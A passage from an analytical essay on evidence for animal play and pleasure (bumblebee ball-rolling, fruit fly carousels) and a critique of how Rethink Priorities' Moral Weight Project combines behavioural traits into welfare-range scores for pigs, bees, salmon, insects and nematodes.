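Researchers training bumblebees to move balls for a reward noticed that the bees often rolled balls for no apparent reason. *Do bumble bees play?* (Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues, 2022) followed this up with three experiments.

In the first, 45 bees from one colony could walk along a clear path from their nest to unlimited sugar solution and pollen. On one side of the path were nine wooden balls that could roll, and on the other were nine stuck to the floor. Over 18 days, with three hours of access a day, the bees rolled balls 910 times, and one bee did so 117 times. Before their first roll, the bees entered the two areas about equally often. Afterwards, 61% of their visits were to the area with the movable balls. The researchers swapped the food between sides every day but do not describe swapping the balls, so some bees may have been returning to a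 familiar side.

Bees rolled balls most when they were three to seven days old. The second experiment tested whether this was because of their age or because the balls were new to them. It introduced balls to 13 young bees and 33 older ones. Eleven of the young bees rolled them, but only 14 of the older ones did.

The third experiment tested whether rolling is rewarding. For two days, 42 female bees walked to their food through a chamber that was sometimes blue and sometimes yellow, and only one color came with movable balls. When the bees then chose between two empty chambers, they tended to pick the color that had come with balls (p = 0.026), although they also generally preferred yellow. This was a good test of whether the bees remembered the chamber fondly, but the other chamber had been empty. Bees might simply prefer a place with objects in it, so a chamber of fixed balls would have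 been a better comparison.

The researchers also considered whether the bees were looking for food, clearing clutter or trying to mate. The bees never probed or bit the balls, and they rolled them in various directions, including toward the path. Males touched the balls 528 times without ever exposing their genitals, and all 16 of their mating attempts were with females. These observations make the three explanations unlikely. Galpayage Dona and colleagues conclude that rolling has "actual hedonic value" for bees, meaning that the bees enjoy it.

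Burghardt agrees that the bees were playing, according to Refractor's *Bees rolling balls first evidence of insect play*. It is unclear whether another laboratory has repeated the color test. In a later experiment that Raihani describes in *Can bees stop doing stuff, please?*, bees rolled a ball under a flower that was out of reach and climbed on the ball to feed. This shows that bees can handle balls skillfully, but they did it for sugar, so it isn't evidence that they enjoy rolling balls.

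### Fruit flies on a carousel

Triphan, Ferreira and Huetteroth (2025), in *Play-like behavior exhibited by the vinegar fly Drosophila melanogaster*, gave fruit flies a small spinning disk. According to Northumbria University's *Flies can choose to play, reveals new study* (2025), each of 95 flies lived alone for 3 to 14 days under a dome with food, water, open space and a disk. The dome was too low for the flies to fly onto the disk. Another 95 flies had a disk that didn't spin.

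Many flies avoided the spinning disk, but others visited it repeatedly and stayed for long periods. With enough flies, we would expect some to spend a lot of time in any given spot, so the strongest evidence comes from a version with two disks that took turns spinning. Flies moved to whichever disk was spinning, which a fly that merely liked a certain spot would not do. The researchers could also tell deliberate visits from accidental ones, which came mainly from flies that otherwise avoided the disk.

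Triphan and colleagues call the behavior "play-like" and suggest that it helps flies learn to distinguish their own movements from movements caused by something else. This explanation doesn't require the flies to enjoy it. Theirs was the first report of the behavior in flies, and it is unclear whether anyone else has replicated the finding.

### Whether something other than pleasure explains it

An insect might roll a ball or ride a disk to explore it. Interest in a new object usually fades from the start, whereas the bees rolled more balls over the first few days before losing interest. In the second experiment, older bees rolled fewer balls than younger bees, even though the balls were new to both. This counts against simple curiosity about something new, though younger bees may just be more curious.

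Flies seem to learn from handling objects. According to Harvard University's *Inquiry & Impact*, flies that handled balls learned the balls' physical properties, and the preferences they formed weakened when researchers silenced a particular group of brain cells. The flies came to prefer balls that don't move, whereas the bees preferred movable ones. *Object learning* (Huetteroth, 2025) points out that knowing whether an object is stable helps in choosing what to do. However, a student poster, *Could fruit flies be playing?*, reports that flies prefer a room with movable beads, so it is unclear whether flies prefer movable or stationary objects.

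Another possible explanation is that rolling balls gives young bees practice for handling flowers. Leipzig University's *Die ethologische Bedeutung von freiwilliger passiver Bewegung* describes a project to test a similar idea in flies, which is whether males court more successfully after riding the carousel. But practice would explain only why the behavior evolved, not what makes a particular bee roll a particular ball. Natural selection could have made practice feel good, or it could have given bees an urge to practice that they don't feel.

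The flies may also simply like being spun. This would matter for whether they were playing, but it would be just as interesting for welfare, because an animal that consciously likes spinning can feel good. But an animal can also seek out a stimulus without feeling anything. Nematodes, for example, repeatedly crawl toward the smell of diacetyl, and few people take this as evidence that they enjoy it.

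The case for pleasure is therefore much stronger in rats than in insects. In rats, choices, calls, judgments about ambiguous signals and the effects of opioid drugs mostly support it. In bees the evidence comes from choices and persistence, and in flies mainly from persistence. Crump and colleagues note that insects have no opioid receptors, so morphine can't be used to test whether a bee enjoys rolling a ball.

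Browning and Birch report that bees become more optimistic about ambiguous signals after an unexpected taste of sugar. Experimenters could use the same test to check whether rolling a ball has this effect and walking past fixed balls does not. A positive result wouldn't show whether the bees' good mood was conscious, but it would bring the evidence closer to what we have for rats.

Even in rats, the inference from play to feeling has a gap. *The rough-and-tumble play of rats as a natural behavior* reports that rats keep their full set of play-fighting moves without the cortex, the outer part of the brain, but need it to adjust to their partner. Someone who thinks conscious feeling requires a cortex could accept that a rat without one plays and still deny that it feels anything. Others might take its play as a reason to doubt that feeling requires a cortex.

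### How good play feels

If we are convinced that an animal enjoys playing, we can conclude that its welfare can rise above zero, which we can't learn from most experiments on pain. But we still don't know how far it can rise.

Play has the same scaling problem as trade-offs. Held and Špinka describe an experiment in which chimpanzees worked as hard to play as for fresh fruit, their favorite food. If play and fruit both felt ten times better, the chimpanzees would make the same choices. Similarly, Hinchcliffe and colleagues' correlation suggests that a rat that calls more enjoys tickling more than a rat that calls less, but both might enjoy it faintly or both intensely.

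Play is also unlikely to be the best experience an animal can have. Animals play when nothing more important is going on. Captive wolves play less in the mating season, and less during feeding than afterwards. If wolves choose by how good things feel, mating and eating feel better to them than play. If play puts a bee at 2 on a welfare scale, its best possible state might be 3 or 50.

More play does not mean more capacity for pleasure. Rats are known for play-fighting, while mice do very little of it, although they run and jump a good deal. *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)* reports that wild-derived rats play less than domesticated ones, but it would be strange to conclude that domestication widened the rats' welfare range.

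### Animals that do not play

No published study seems to report play in nematodes, and nobody seems to have looked for it. Burghardt's survey of play across the animal kingdom covers insects, octopuses and crustaceans but doesn't mention any nematodes. Triphan and colleagues list earlier reports of invertebrate play only in wasps, spiders and bumblebees.

Play would be hard to recognize in a worm. Worms have no limbs for handling a ball, and laboratory worms usually live on a flat plate with little on it but the bacteria they eat. An experimenter could offer worms a choice between still and gently moving surfaces, as Triphan and colleagues did with flies. But even if worms preferred the moving surface, they might be following a simple attraction, as they do with odors.

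Burghardt's theory of play also predicts that worms wouldn't play, whether or not they can feel good. He thinks play requires surplus resources, such as spare energy, a body capable of sustained activity, and enough time in safety, which parents often provide. He developed the idea to explain why reptiles play so little. Most get no parental care, and their metabolic rate is about a tenth of a typical mammal's. Nematodes get no parental care either, and they live only a few weeks. Natural selection might favor worms that spend this time feeding and reproducing rather than playing, even if feeding gives them great pleasure.

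How much we learn from failing to find play therefore depends on how likely the animal would be to play if it could feel good. Suppose we start out 50% confident that a species can feel good, and assume that it would never play if it couldn't. If a species that can feel good has an 80% chance of playing, as a rat might, then a thorough search that finds no play should lower our confidence to 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or about 17%. If the chance is only 10%, as it might be for a worm, the same result should lower our confidence only to 0.45 ÷ 0.95, or about 47%. Nobody has done this search in nematodes, so our confidence for them should stay at 50%.

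## How indicators are combined into a score

Trade-offs, repertoires, learning and play are each weak evidence of how much an animal can feel. But a donor who must choose between helping hens and helping shrimp needs a number for each, so researchers have tried to combine many such indicators into one score. The most thorough attempt is Rethink Priorities' Moral Weight Project. Its team looked for more than 90 traits in eleven farmed species, totaled the results for each species, and compared the total with a human's.

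### From theories to grades

Rethink Priorities chose traits using the three accounts of what feelings are for: representing what is good or bad for an animal, comparing options, and learning. It argues that, on all three, an animal's feelings may be linked to how complex its concepts and decisions are and how rich its emotional life is. The list therefore includes reversal learning, parental care, anxiety-like behavior and transitive inference (working out that A beats C from knowing that A beats B and B beats C). Some traits are physiological rather than behavioral.

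Specialists in birds, fish, insects and other animals then searched the published research. If they found nothing about a species, they looked at its family and then its order, and used those results when it seemed reasonable to generalize. They planned to spend up to an hour on each combination of species and trait but often spent two or three. With about a thousand combinations, the search may have taken 2,000 hours or more.

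The reviewers gave each combination of species and trait one of five grades: likely no, lean no, unknown, lean yes or likely yes. The grades depend partly on how strict the grader is. At first, honey bees got a lean yes for transitive inference and pigs got a lean no, because the reviewers had held the two animals to different standards. The team raised pigs to lean yes. People who had not worked on the original reviews then rechecked 15% of the traits for each species. According to Rethink Priorities, they never changed a yes to a no or a no to a yes, but they changed a handful of unknowns to lean yes. This suggests that different people read the same studies in much the same way, though the studies could still be wrong.

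### Adding up the traits

The simplest way to turn the grades into a score is to average them:

score = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

Here *n* is the number of traits, and each *p* is the probability that the animal has a particular trait. The team assumed that humans have every trait, so a human scores 1. An animal's score is its estimated welfare range as a fraction of a human's.

The table shows what each grade means and how much it adds to the sum on average.

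| Grade | Stated probability that the species has the trait | Average value in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Likely yes | 75–100% | 0.875 |
| Lean yes | 50–75% | 0.625 |
| Unknown | 50% | 0 |
| Lean no | 25–50% | 0.375 |
| Likely no | 0–25% | 0.125 |

Suppose the list has 80 traits, and an animal gets 40 likely yeses, 10 lean yeses and 30 unknowns. Its score is (40 × 0.875 + 10 × 0.625) ÷ 80 = 41.25 ÷ 80, or 0.52. If researchers had studied the same animal less, so that it had only 20 likely yeses and everything else was unknown, its score would be 17.5 ÷ 80, or 0.22. Its estimated welfare range would be less than half as large, even though the animal is the same.

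The project also simulated the uncertainty. Duffy explains in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* that for a trait graded likely yes, the program drew a random probability between 0.75 and 1, then used it to decide at random whether the simulated animal had the trait. It did this for every trait and repeated the process 10,000 times. On average this gives the same score as the formula, but it also shows how much the scores vary. For the well-studied animal above, about 90% of the simulated scores would fall between 0.46 and 0.57.

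That is a narrow range for something so uncertain. The program determines each trait separately, so an error that favors the animal on one trait tends to cancel an error against it on another. The errors would not cancel if the graders were too generous on every trait, or if the traits had little to do with feeling. Duffy acknowledges that the simulated distributions do not reflect doubts about the method itself.

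### Traits that nobody has studied

Counting unknown traits as absent is cautious in one respect, because it makes animals look less like humans. Duffy says it probably leads to underestimates for several species. But it also favors animals that have been studied more. *A theoretical approach to improving interspecies welfare comparisons* (2023), a paper on the project's method, reports good evidence that pigs can take another's perspective. Pigs learn to follow others that know where food is, and the pigs with that knowledge change their behavior to avoid being exploited. Hardly anyone has tested chickens for this ability. If a pig gets most of a point for it and a chicken gets nothing, the difference comes from what researchers chose to study.

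Oddly, the scoring can also raise an animal's estimated welfare range when researchers find evidence that it lacks the relevant abilities. Suppose they test the less-studied animal for its 60 unknown traits and conclude in every case that it probably lacks the trait. Each unknown becomes a likely no, which is worth 0.125 instead of 0, so the animal's score rises from 0.22 to 0.31, and its estimated welfare range goes up by two-fifths.

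*A theoretical approach* also discusses leaving unknown traits out of the average or filling them in from the species being compared. The next table applies both methods to the two invented animals, along with one that treats an "unknown" grade as 50%, its stated meaning.

| Treatment of unknown traits | Well-studied animal | Less-studied animal |
|---|---|---|
| Count as absent, as the project did | 0.52 | 0.22 |
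| Count as 50% likely | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Leave out of the average | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Fill in from the well-studied animal | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Leaving unknowns out would reverse the ranking. It would also favor little-studied species, because scientists tend to test for abilities they expect to find. Filling in the gaps makes the two animals equal by assumption. Counting unknowns as 50% likely would give an animal that nobody has studied half of a human's welfare range, though this method seems fairest between species. When one species has been studied much more than another, a large part of the gap between their scores may reflect the research rather than the animals. The problem is worst for emotional traits, which are among the least studied and may be the most relevant to feeling.

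### Other models

Duffy combined eight models with equal weight, one of which is the simple average. All eight start from the same grades, but some give five times as much weight to the traits the team was most confident about. If 10 of the 80 traits got this extra weight, the well-studied animal would score 0.64 with a likely yes for all ten and 0.34 with all ten unknown.

Another model cubes the total before comparing it with a human's, as if each further trait added more than the one before. This lowers the well-studied animal's score from 0.52 to 0.14 and the less-studied animal's from 0.22 to 0.01. A different model divides an animal's emotional traits by its cognitive traits, on the idea that thinking may dilute feeling. Suppose a human has 30 emotional traits and 50 cognitive ones, and an animal has 20 emotional traits and 10 cognitive ones. The animal's ratio is 20 ÷ 10 = 2 and the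 human's is 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6, so the animal would have more than three times the human's welfare range.

The team built four other models but left them out. The Equality Model gives every species the same range, so critics could have said that including it biased the results in favor of animals. The Quantitative Model had too much missing data. The Grouped Proxy Model, which clusters related traits, and a model based on just-noticeable differences both needed assumptions beyond those of the project.

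Two adjustments came after the traits were added up, one of them for how fast experience runs. Some animals can still see a light flicker at speeds where it looks steady to us, and they may have more moments of experience per second. Jason Schukraft, who had studied the question for Rethink Priorities, put the chance that such differences exist and matter morally at about 70%, and the chance that flicker vision roughly tracks them at about 40%. Multiplying the two gives 28%. For an animal that sees flicker at twice the human rate, the expected adjustment is 0.72 × 1 + 0.28 × 2 = 1.28, which raises its score by 28%.

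The other adjustment multiplies the score by the probability that the animal is sentient. The team started from three researchers' earlier estimates, then raised the probability for species that show more markers of sentience than can occur unconsciously in humans and lowered it for species that show fewer. Duffy dampened the effect by raising the ratio of the two counts to the power of ¼, so a twofold difference counts as only about 1.19-fold, and says that ½ or ⅙ would have been equally justified.

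Some traits count toward both an animal's probability of sentience and its welfare range, so one experiment can raise the animal's score twice. The simulation keeps the two consistent, but an animal that nobody has studied still misses both increases.

The complexity of these calculations may matter less than it seems. Laing (2024), in *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?*, found that the project's middle estimates are close to the percentage of behavioral traits an animal has, multiplied by its probability of sentience.

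In the book that followed, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, Fischer and his colleagues gave 60% of the weight to the simple sum, 30% to a model based on features of the nervous system such as neuron counts, and 10% to the equality model that they had earlier left out. The nervous system model gives a small animal a range close to zero, so if the animal's traits add up to 0.52, its combined range is about 0.6 × 0.52 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.41. An animal with none of the traits would still get 0.1 if it is sentient.

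Researchers can also grade the evidence without producing a fraction. *A theoretical approach* describes a review of octopuses, crabs and their relatives by Birch and colleagues (2021), who checked each group against eight criteria for sentience. They called the evidence "extremely strong" if an animal met seven or eight, "strong" for five or six, "substantial" for three or four, and "some" for two. These grades avoid false precision, but they concern whether an animal feels, not how much it can feel. They also depend on how much researchers have studied the animal, since one tested on only four criteria can't get above "substantial".

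### Weights and double counting

Adding traits into a score requires a weight for each one, and nobody knows what the weights should be. Rethink Priorities says its estimates could change significantly if having a self-concept mattered ten times as much as parental care. It kept traits that some of its researchers doubted because each is relevant to welfare range according to at least one theory of feeling or version of hedonism.

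*A theoretical approach* proposes asking a panel of experts to set the weights. They would answer a questionnaire at least twice, seeing an anonymous summary of everyone's answers between rounds. Each run of the simulation would use one randomly chosen expert's weights, so disagreement among the experts would widen the spread of results. This would be an improvement, but the experts would have to judge how much parental care adds to the intensity of feeling, which nobody has measured.

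The weights on whole models raise the same problem. A commenter on Laing's article imagines asking seven-year-olds how gravity weakens with distance. The correct exponent is −2. If 60% of the children chose −2, 20% chose −20 and 20% chose −200, the average would be −45.2, far from the correct answer. Averaging helps only if the people choosing know something about the answer.

The traits also overlap. *Two critiques of Rethink Priorities' Moral Weights project* points out that pigs are rated "likely yes" on five separate traits: anxiety-like, fear-like, depression-like and panic-like behavior, and flexible self-protection. However, an animal that shows fear will probably show anxiety and panic too.

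Double counting inflates the scores if the traits that animals usually have overlap more than the traits that they usually lack. Merging those five traits into one would lower the well-studied animal's score only from 0.52 to 0.50, because it would shorten the list as well as reduce the animal's total. If all 40 of its likely yeses were really eight groups of five overlapping traits, its score would be (8 × 0.875 + 6.25) ÷ 48, or 0.28. But if the 30 unknown traits were instead really six groups of five, its score would rise to 0.74. The traits that animals usually have may well overlap more, because researchers have many names for signs of distress.

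Fischer accepts that double counting is a problem and that it is hard to solve with this approach. He adds that if traits relevant to intensity cluster, this would be some evidence that welfare ranges don't differ much between species. But the traits could also cluster because they all come from the same simple mechanism, and then we would learn little more from finding five of them than from finding one.

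### Present or absent

Recording how much of each trait an animal has, not just whether it has it, could change the scores considerably. Fischer and his colleagues imagine discovering that reversal learning has ten levels and that shrimp reach only the second. Changing one trait on a list of 80 could lower the score by at most about 0.01. But if the well-studied animal had all its traits at a fifth of the human level, its score would fall from 0.52 to 0.10.

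Rethink Priorities scored traits only as present or absent because most traits have no agreed scale. Human parental care differs from a chicken's, but any way of measuring the difference might build in a preference for the human kind. Although this is a good reason not to invent scales, the result still isn't neutral, because giving a chicken full credit for parental care is also a judgment about how much its care counts.

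Laing, who runs a charity that helps people, makes the related objection that pigs showing anxiety-like behavior get the same credit as humans, even if human anxiety involves far more going on in the brain and feels more intense. He guesses that discounting for this would lower the estimates by a factor of two to ten. He also thinks the project favored animals by its choice of researchers, by assuming hedonism, and by giving little weight to neuron counts. He estimates that less animal-friendly choices could have lowered the results by a factor of 5 to 500.

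Fischer replies that what matters is whether the choices were wrong, not whether they favored animals. He argues that a discount would need a principled basis, because otherwise people would set it to match their prejudices. He also lists choices that went against animals. The team counted unknown traits as absent, gave considerable weight to features of the nervous system that he thinks exaggerate the differences, and ignored abilities that humans lack, such as sensing magnetic fields.

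As he says, nobody has shown how to set the discount, but applying none sets it at zero, and that needs a reason too. He argues that researchers shouldn't assume differences they can't justify, so the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks a pig's anxiety is milder than a person's. Someone who thinks a much smaller brain is already a reason to expect weaker feelings will put the burden on those who think the pig's anxiety is just as strong.

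Averaging makes this disagreement hard to resolve within the model. Fischer points out that a 20% chance that animals have no welfare range at all would lower the estimates by much less than a factor of ten. They would fall by a fifth, and a tenfold drop would take a 90% chance. The average therefore stays high as long as we give moderate weight to any model with a high result.

### Few negative results

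The reviewers rarely found evidence that an animal lacks a trait. Journals prefer positive results, so scientists have an incentive to test for abilities they expect to find. Rethink Priorities concedes that its estimates may be too high for this reason and suggests that a discount of 25% to 50% might make sense, but not one of 90%. It argues that animals keep surprising researchers, so some of the unknown traits will turn out to be present.

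Unknown traits already count as zero, so the lack of negative results inflates the score mainly if some positive results are wrong. *A theoretical approach* notes that parts of the research on animal cognition have low replication rates, partly because samples are small. If a quarter of the yeses for the well-studied animal should have been zeros, its score would drop from 0.52 to 0.39.

Scientists don't treat all species alike, either. When a small reef fish, the cleaner wrasse, appeared to recognize itself in a mirror, critics questioned the controls and doubted that a fish scraping its body was comparable to an ape touching a mark on its face. The paper suggests that people may demand stronger evidence of abilities in animals they think of as simple. Such a bias would lower the scores of fish and invertebrates.

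### Nothing to check the answer against

If we knew the true welfare range of even a few animals, we could see which traits predict it and drop the rest. Rethink Priorities says it has no independent way to check its estimates, and gives this as a reason to include many traits. But a longer list improves the estimates only if most of the added traits are relevant.

Heather Browning explains in *Welfare comparisons within and across species* that when two animals differ on some measure, they may differ in how they feel, or they may feel the same and differ in how their feelings affect the measure. We can't tell which from the data alone.

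*Two critiques* argues that there is at least an indirect check. Black soldier flies, which have about 100,000 neurons, show 12 of the 46 traits it considers. This could mean that flies matter more than we thought, or that the traits are poor indicators. *Two critiques* suggests starting with a 20% chance that depression-like behavior indicates sentience and a 0.01% chance that the flies are sentient.

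Suppose that a genuine marker of sentience appears in all sentient animals and no others, that a useless one appears in half of all animals, and that we are 20% confident that a certain behavior is a genuine marker. If we start out almost certain that flies feel nothing, finding the behavior in flies lowers our confidence in the marker to about 0.005%, and we remain almost certain that flies feel nothing. If we instead start with a 30% chance that flies are sentient, our confidence in the marker falls only to 13%, and the probability that flies are sentient rises to 39%.

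Fischer replies that 0.01% is probably overconfident, since we understand consciousness so poorly. That seems right, and it greatly weakens the objection. But even with a higher figure, finding the trait in flies lowers our confidence in the trait as an indicator, and the project's welfare range scores don't account for this.

### Brobin's criticism

Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, repeats several of these objections and adds two about the form of the score. One is that the score depends on how many traits are on the list. He argues that if the team had used 5,000 traits, cognitively sophisticated animals would probably have had many more of the narrow ones. Suppose we add 4,920 traits to the list of 80, and the well-studied animal has only 5% of the new ones. Its score drops from 0.52 to 0.06, although our beliefs about the original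 80 haven't changed.

Brobin also objects that someone could reasonably apply a logarithm or an exponential to the scores, which would change them enormously. The cubed model shows how much difference this can make. He concludes that another group of experts would probably have produced very different numbers, because the field is so new and the project involved so many personal judgments.

Fischer agreed with all of these limitations in a reply the next day and said that he had never taken the precise numbers very seriously. He added that the errors go in different directions, since correcting for neglected species would raise the estimates for fish and flies, while scoring traits by degree would lower some estimates. He called the models "toy models" that nobody should trust on their own, and said they make sense only alongside separate arguments that, if hedonism is true, species probably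 don't differ much in how much welfare they can have. He also said that we should have low confidence in the alternatives.

The second point is the most important. If the main reason to expect small differences doesn't come from the score, the score mostly illustrates that expectation rather than supporting it. Readers who don't share the expectation have little reason to be persuaded by the result.

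In the same discussion, Vasco Grilo reported that the book's estimates closely follow the number of neurons raised to the power of 0.188. By that pattern, an animal with a thousand times as many neurons as another would have only about 3.7 times its estimated welfare range. Brobin suggests that animals may need more neurons to have more of the listed abilities. The score may therefore reflect brain size, but with much smaller differences between animals.

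### A second version

Rethink Priorities' *Valuing Impacts Across Species* (2024) proposes scoring traits by degree. Researchers would try to build scales that work across the animal kingdom, look for traits that already have scales, and, where neither is possible, estimate the degree of a trait from an animal's general cognitive abilities. This last method could make double counting worse, because one judgment about how sophisticated an animal is would affect many scores.

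The same agenda includes estimates for theories of welfare other than hedonism. It also includes the option of skipping the welfare range and comparing particular experiences directly, such as a chicken's sore feet and a person's headache from malaria. We could compare how much of the individual's attention each one takes up, though attention is an uncertain guide to how bad a feeling is.

In the discussion of Laing (2025), in *Do we need a new Moral Weights Project?*, Fischer said that the team would like to reuse its data in a Bayesian model, adapted from one it had built to study consciousness in digital systems. A Bayesian model starts from an initial estimate and revises it according to how much more likely each finding would be if the welfare range were large than if it were small. A trait that nobody had studied would leave the estimate unchanged instead of lowering it. Overlapping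 traits could also count for less, if the model included how they are related. But someone would still have to estimate how likely an animal with a small welfare range is to show, for instance, reversal learning, and there are no animals with known welfare ranges on which to base that estimate.

Fischer also wants to combine very different methods of estimation rather than refine the list of traits. Laing would prefer a new team that starts almost from scratch, includes skeptics about animal sentience, and excludes everyone who worked on the original project. Fischer welcomes other approaches, including ones less favorable to animals, but would prefer a consortium because he thinks the full problem is too large for separate teams. He says a lack of funding has long kept his own team from doing more work.

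## Where worms, insects and rodents rank

The table rates each kind of animal on each of the four indicators. For repertoires, it ranks the animals by the software counts, although the programs counted different things in each animal.

| Indicator | Nematode worms | Insects | Rodents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-offs | Yes, through a simple circuit | Yes, using memory | Yes, on a common scale |
| Behavioral repertoire | Second | Largest | Smallest |
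| Flexible learning | Limited | Advanced | Advanced |
| Play | Nobody has looked | Some evidence | Strong evidence |

Rodents rank first, insects second and worms last on both trade-offs and play. On learning, insects and rodents are about level and worms are behind. By repertoire size, the fruit fly ranks first, the worm second and the mouse last. This conflict is a better reason to distrust the repertoire counts than to distrust the other indicators.

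Insects don't all rank together. The evidence on trade-offs and play is stronger for bees than for flies, but Crump and colleagues found that adult flies meet more criteria for pain than bees.

These verdicts show an order, but not how far apart the animals are. For that, we need the scores.

### The published scores

Rethink Priorities published scores for its eleven farmed species as fractions of the human welfare range. The table shows the scores for five of these species, with average probabilities of sentience from Duffy. For each animal, 90% of the simulated scores lie between the low and high figures.

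| Animal | Low | Median | High | Probability of sentience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 | 0.93 |
| Bee | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 | 0.47 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 | 0.45 |
| Black soldier fly | 0 | 0.013 | 0.196 | 0.29 |
| Silkworm | 0 | 0.002 | 0.073 | 0.08 |

The scores account for the chance that the animal feels nothing. By median score, a pig's welfare range is about 7 times a bee's and 40 times a black soldier fly's. But a bee's score could be anywhere from zero to nearly half a human's, and a pig's could be anywhere from almost zero to slightly more than a human's.

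The pig's low figure is so small because of a single model. The published scores combine eight models based on traits with a ninth that sets an animal's range equal to its neuron count divided by a human's. For a pig, that is 0.005. About 11% of the simulated scores come from this model, which is enough to determine the low figure. Without that model, the low figure rises to 0.199, while the median rises by only about a tenth.

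The order at the bottom of the table depends heavily on the probability of sentience. Dividing each animal's average score by its average probability of sentience gives a rough estimate of the range it would have if it were sentient. The estimate is 0.52 for pigs, 0.32 for bees, 0.22 for silkworms and 0.15 for black soldier flies, so silkworms move ahead of the flies.

Silkworms come last in the published scores mainly because the team thought them unlikely to feel anything. It had no earlier estimate of that likelihood for silkworms, so it started from the one for earthworms, which averages 11%, even though silkworms are moth caterpillars. For black soldier flies, it started from the estimate for fruit flies, which is more than 40%. Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, points out that the central complex, a brain region that may matter for insect sentience, is not fully developed in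 larvae. That is some reason to rate a caterpillar below an adult insect, but it doesn't make an earthworm a good substitute.

Missing research also lowers the scores. According to Faunalytics' *The Moral Weight Project Explained*, most of the grades for black soldier flies and silkworms were "unknown", which the scoring counts as absent.

Researchers disagree about whether a missing trait should count against an animal, even on the simpler question of whether it is conscious. In *Can a marker approach exclude?*, Branding points out that someone who had studied only corkscrews might wrongly conclude that a bottle opener needs a screw, when some work by air pressure. Similarly, if researchers find a marker by studying human brains, its absence in an insect may mean only that consciousness works differently in insects. If they choose a marker because it shows that feelings are performing their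 function, its absence could be evidence against consciousness, since we can observe that the function isn't being performed. Rethink Priorities chose its traits in the second way, so it can reasonably count failures against an animal. But nobody has tested silkworms for most of the traits, so the missing results don't count as failures.

Fischer has since said that the team now stands behind only the figures in its book. The book's average for black soldier flies is 0.073, about two-thirds higher than the earlier average of 0.044. The earlier figure of 0.013 is a median, so it isn't directly comparable with the book's average. The average for pigs fell slightly, from 0.48 to 0.44. The pig average was therefore 11 times the black soldier fly average in the earlier scores and is 6 times as large in the book. The book has no estimate for silkworms or any other larva.

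Rethink Priorities has more confidence in much broader claims. Assuming the animals are sentient and hedonism is true, it is 65% confident that the ranges of humans and the vertebrates it studied are within a factor of 10 of each other, and 60% confident that the ranges of the invertebrates it studied are within a factor of 100 of those vertebrates' ranges. The second claim is compatible with a bee having half a pig's range or a fiftieth of it, so it is almost no help in comparing bees with flies.

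### What a rat would score

The eleven species didn't include a rodent. The closest mammal among them was the pig, and a rat would probably score about the same as a pig or slightly higher.

A rat's probability of sentience would be close to a pig's 93%. Birch writes that very few people he has met can sustain a doubt that all mammals, including rats, are sentient. Rats also show traits that raise an animal's score on the list, such as reversal learning, play and fear. Because scientists have studied rats so much, fewer of their traits would be unknown. Each trait that goes from unknown to "likely yes" adds 0.875 ÷ 80, or about 0.011, to the simple sum. If a rat had ten more such traits than a pig, its sum would be about 0.11 higher.

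The neuron model would have the opposite effect, because a rat has around 200 million neurons, while Rethink Priorities used 430 million for a pig. But it would give the rat 0.002 instead of 0.005, a difference that hardly matters because the model has only a ninth of the weight.

I would be surprised if a rat scored below 0.4 or above 0.7. A mouse would probably score slightly lower, since it differs from a rat mainly in how much it play-fights. If a rat outscored a pig, that would be largely because rats are laboratory animals, which is no reason to think they can suffer more.

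### Why bees outrank salmon

Bees have a higher median welfare range than salmon, at 0.071 against 0.056. Rethink Priorities finds it implausible that bees have the larger welfare range, but it let the result stand for four reasons. It worries that people are biased in favor of vertebrates, it thinks bees are very impressive, the plausible estimates for the two animals overlap a great deal, and it knows of no way to adjust the scores that wouldn't be arbitrary.

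The overlap is the best of these reasons. The salmon's high figure is above the bee's, so the scores give almost no support to either order. The worry about bias is also fair, but bias could affect the result in either direction, and one of the team's choices disadvantaged the salmon.

The team had no earlier estimate of the probability that salmon are sentient, just as it had none for silkworms, so it used its estimate for crabs, 45%. This fits poorly with its view that there is no good argument for putting the probability below 30% for salmon, while the corresponding limit for the invertebrates it studied is 1%. If salmon had a chicken's probability of sentience, 88%, their average score would rise from 0.14 to about 0.26, well above the bee's 0.15. A probability of 49% would be enough to match the bee's score.

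Someone who thinks fish are much less likely than chickens to be sentient could still defend the published order. But the order doesn't show that a bee does more than a salmon, or that it would feel more if both are sentient. Bees are at 0.32 and salmon at 0.30 on the rough estimates that assume sentience.

### The dispute over nematodes

Rethink Priorities never published a score for nematodes. Duffy has said that the method isn't appropriate for organisms without a complex brain or nervous system. Fischer considered adult insects the limit of what the method could handle, and included silkworms to see what the models would imply.

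Grilo (2025), in *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants*, applied the method to nematodes anyway. He found an early spreadsheet with the team's calculations of a nematode's range, assuming sentience, under two of the nine models. The range was 0.0456 under the model that cubes the total and 0.389 under a model based only on traits related to pleasure and pain. To be cautious, Grilo counted the other seven models as zero, which gives an average of 0.048 across all nine. He multiplied this by the team's 6.8% probability that nematodes are sentient and got 0.0033.

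This is larger than the published median for silkworms. Both models also rated nematodes above shrimp. A likely reason is that *C. elegans* is one of the most studied animals in biology, so fewer of its traits are unknown. Duffy says the spreadsheet came from a very early draft, which she linked to by mistake, and that nobody should treat it as the team's position.

Even a tiny score per worm adds up to a huge total because there are so many worms. Grilo uses an estimate of 10²¹ nematodes, or about 120 billion for each person. At 0.0033 per worm, their combined welfare range is 400 million times that of all humans. Grilo thinks 0.0033 is much too high. He prefers to multiply an animal's score by the ratio of its neuron count to a human's, then take the square root of the product. For a worm with 302 neurons, this gives about 0.0000034, which still makes the combined welfare range of nematodes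 400,000 times that of all humans.

A donor can't yet decide what to do from these totals, because they measure how much welfare the worms could have, not how much anyone can change it. Grilo is also unsure whether a typical nematode's life is good or bad. A project that reduces their numbers would help them if their lives are bad and harm them if their lives are good.

Fischer had replied to Grilo and Laing in an earlier discussion. Laing had argued that the method guarantees a fairly high score to any animal that shows simple pain-related behavior. Fischer gave a counterexample:

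0.005 × 0.875 × 5/80 ≈ 0.00027

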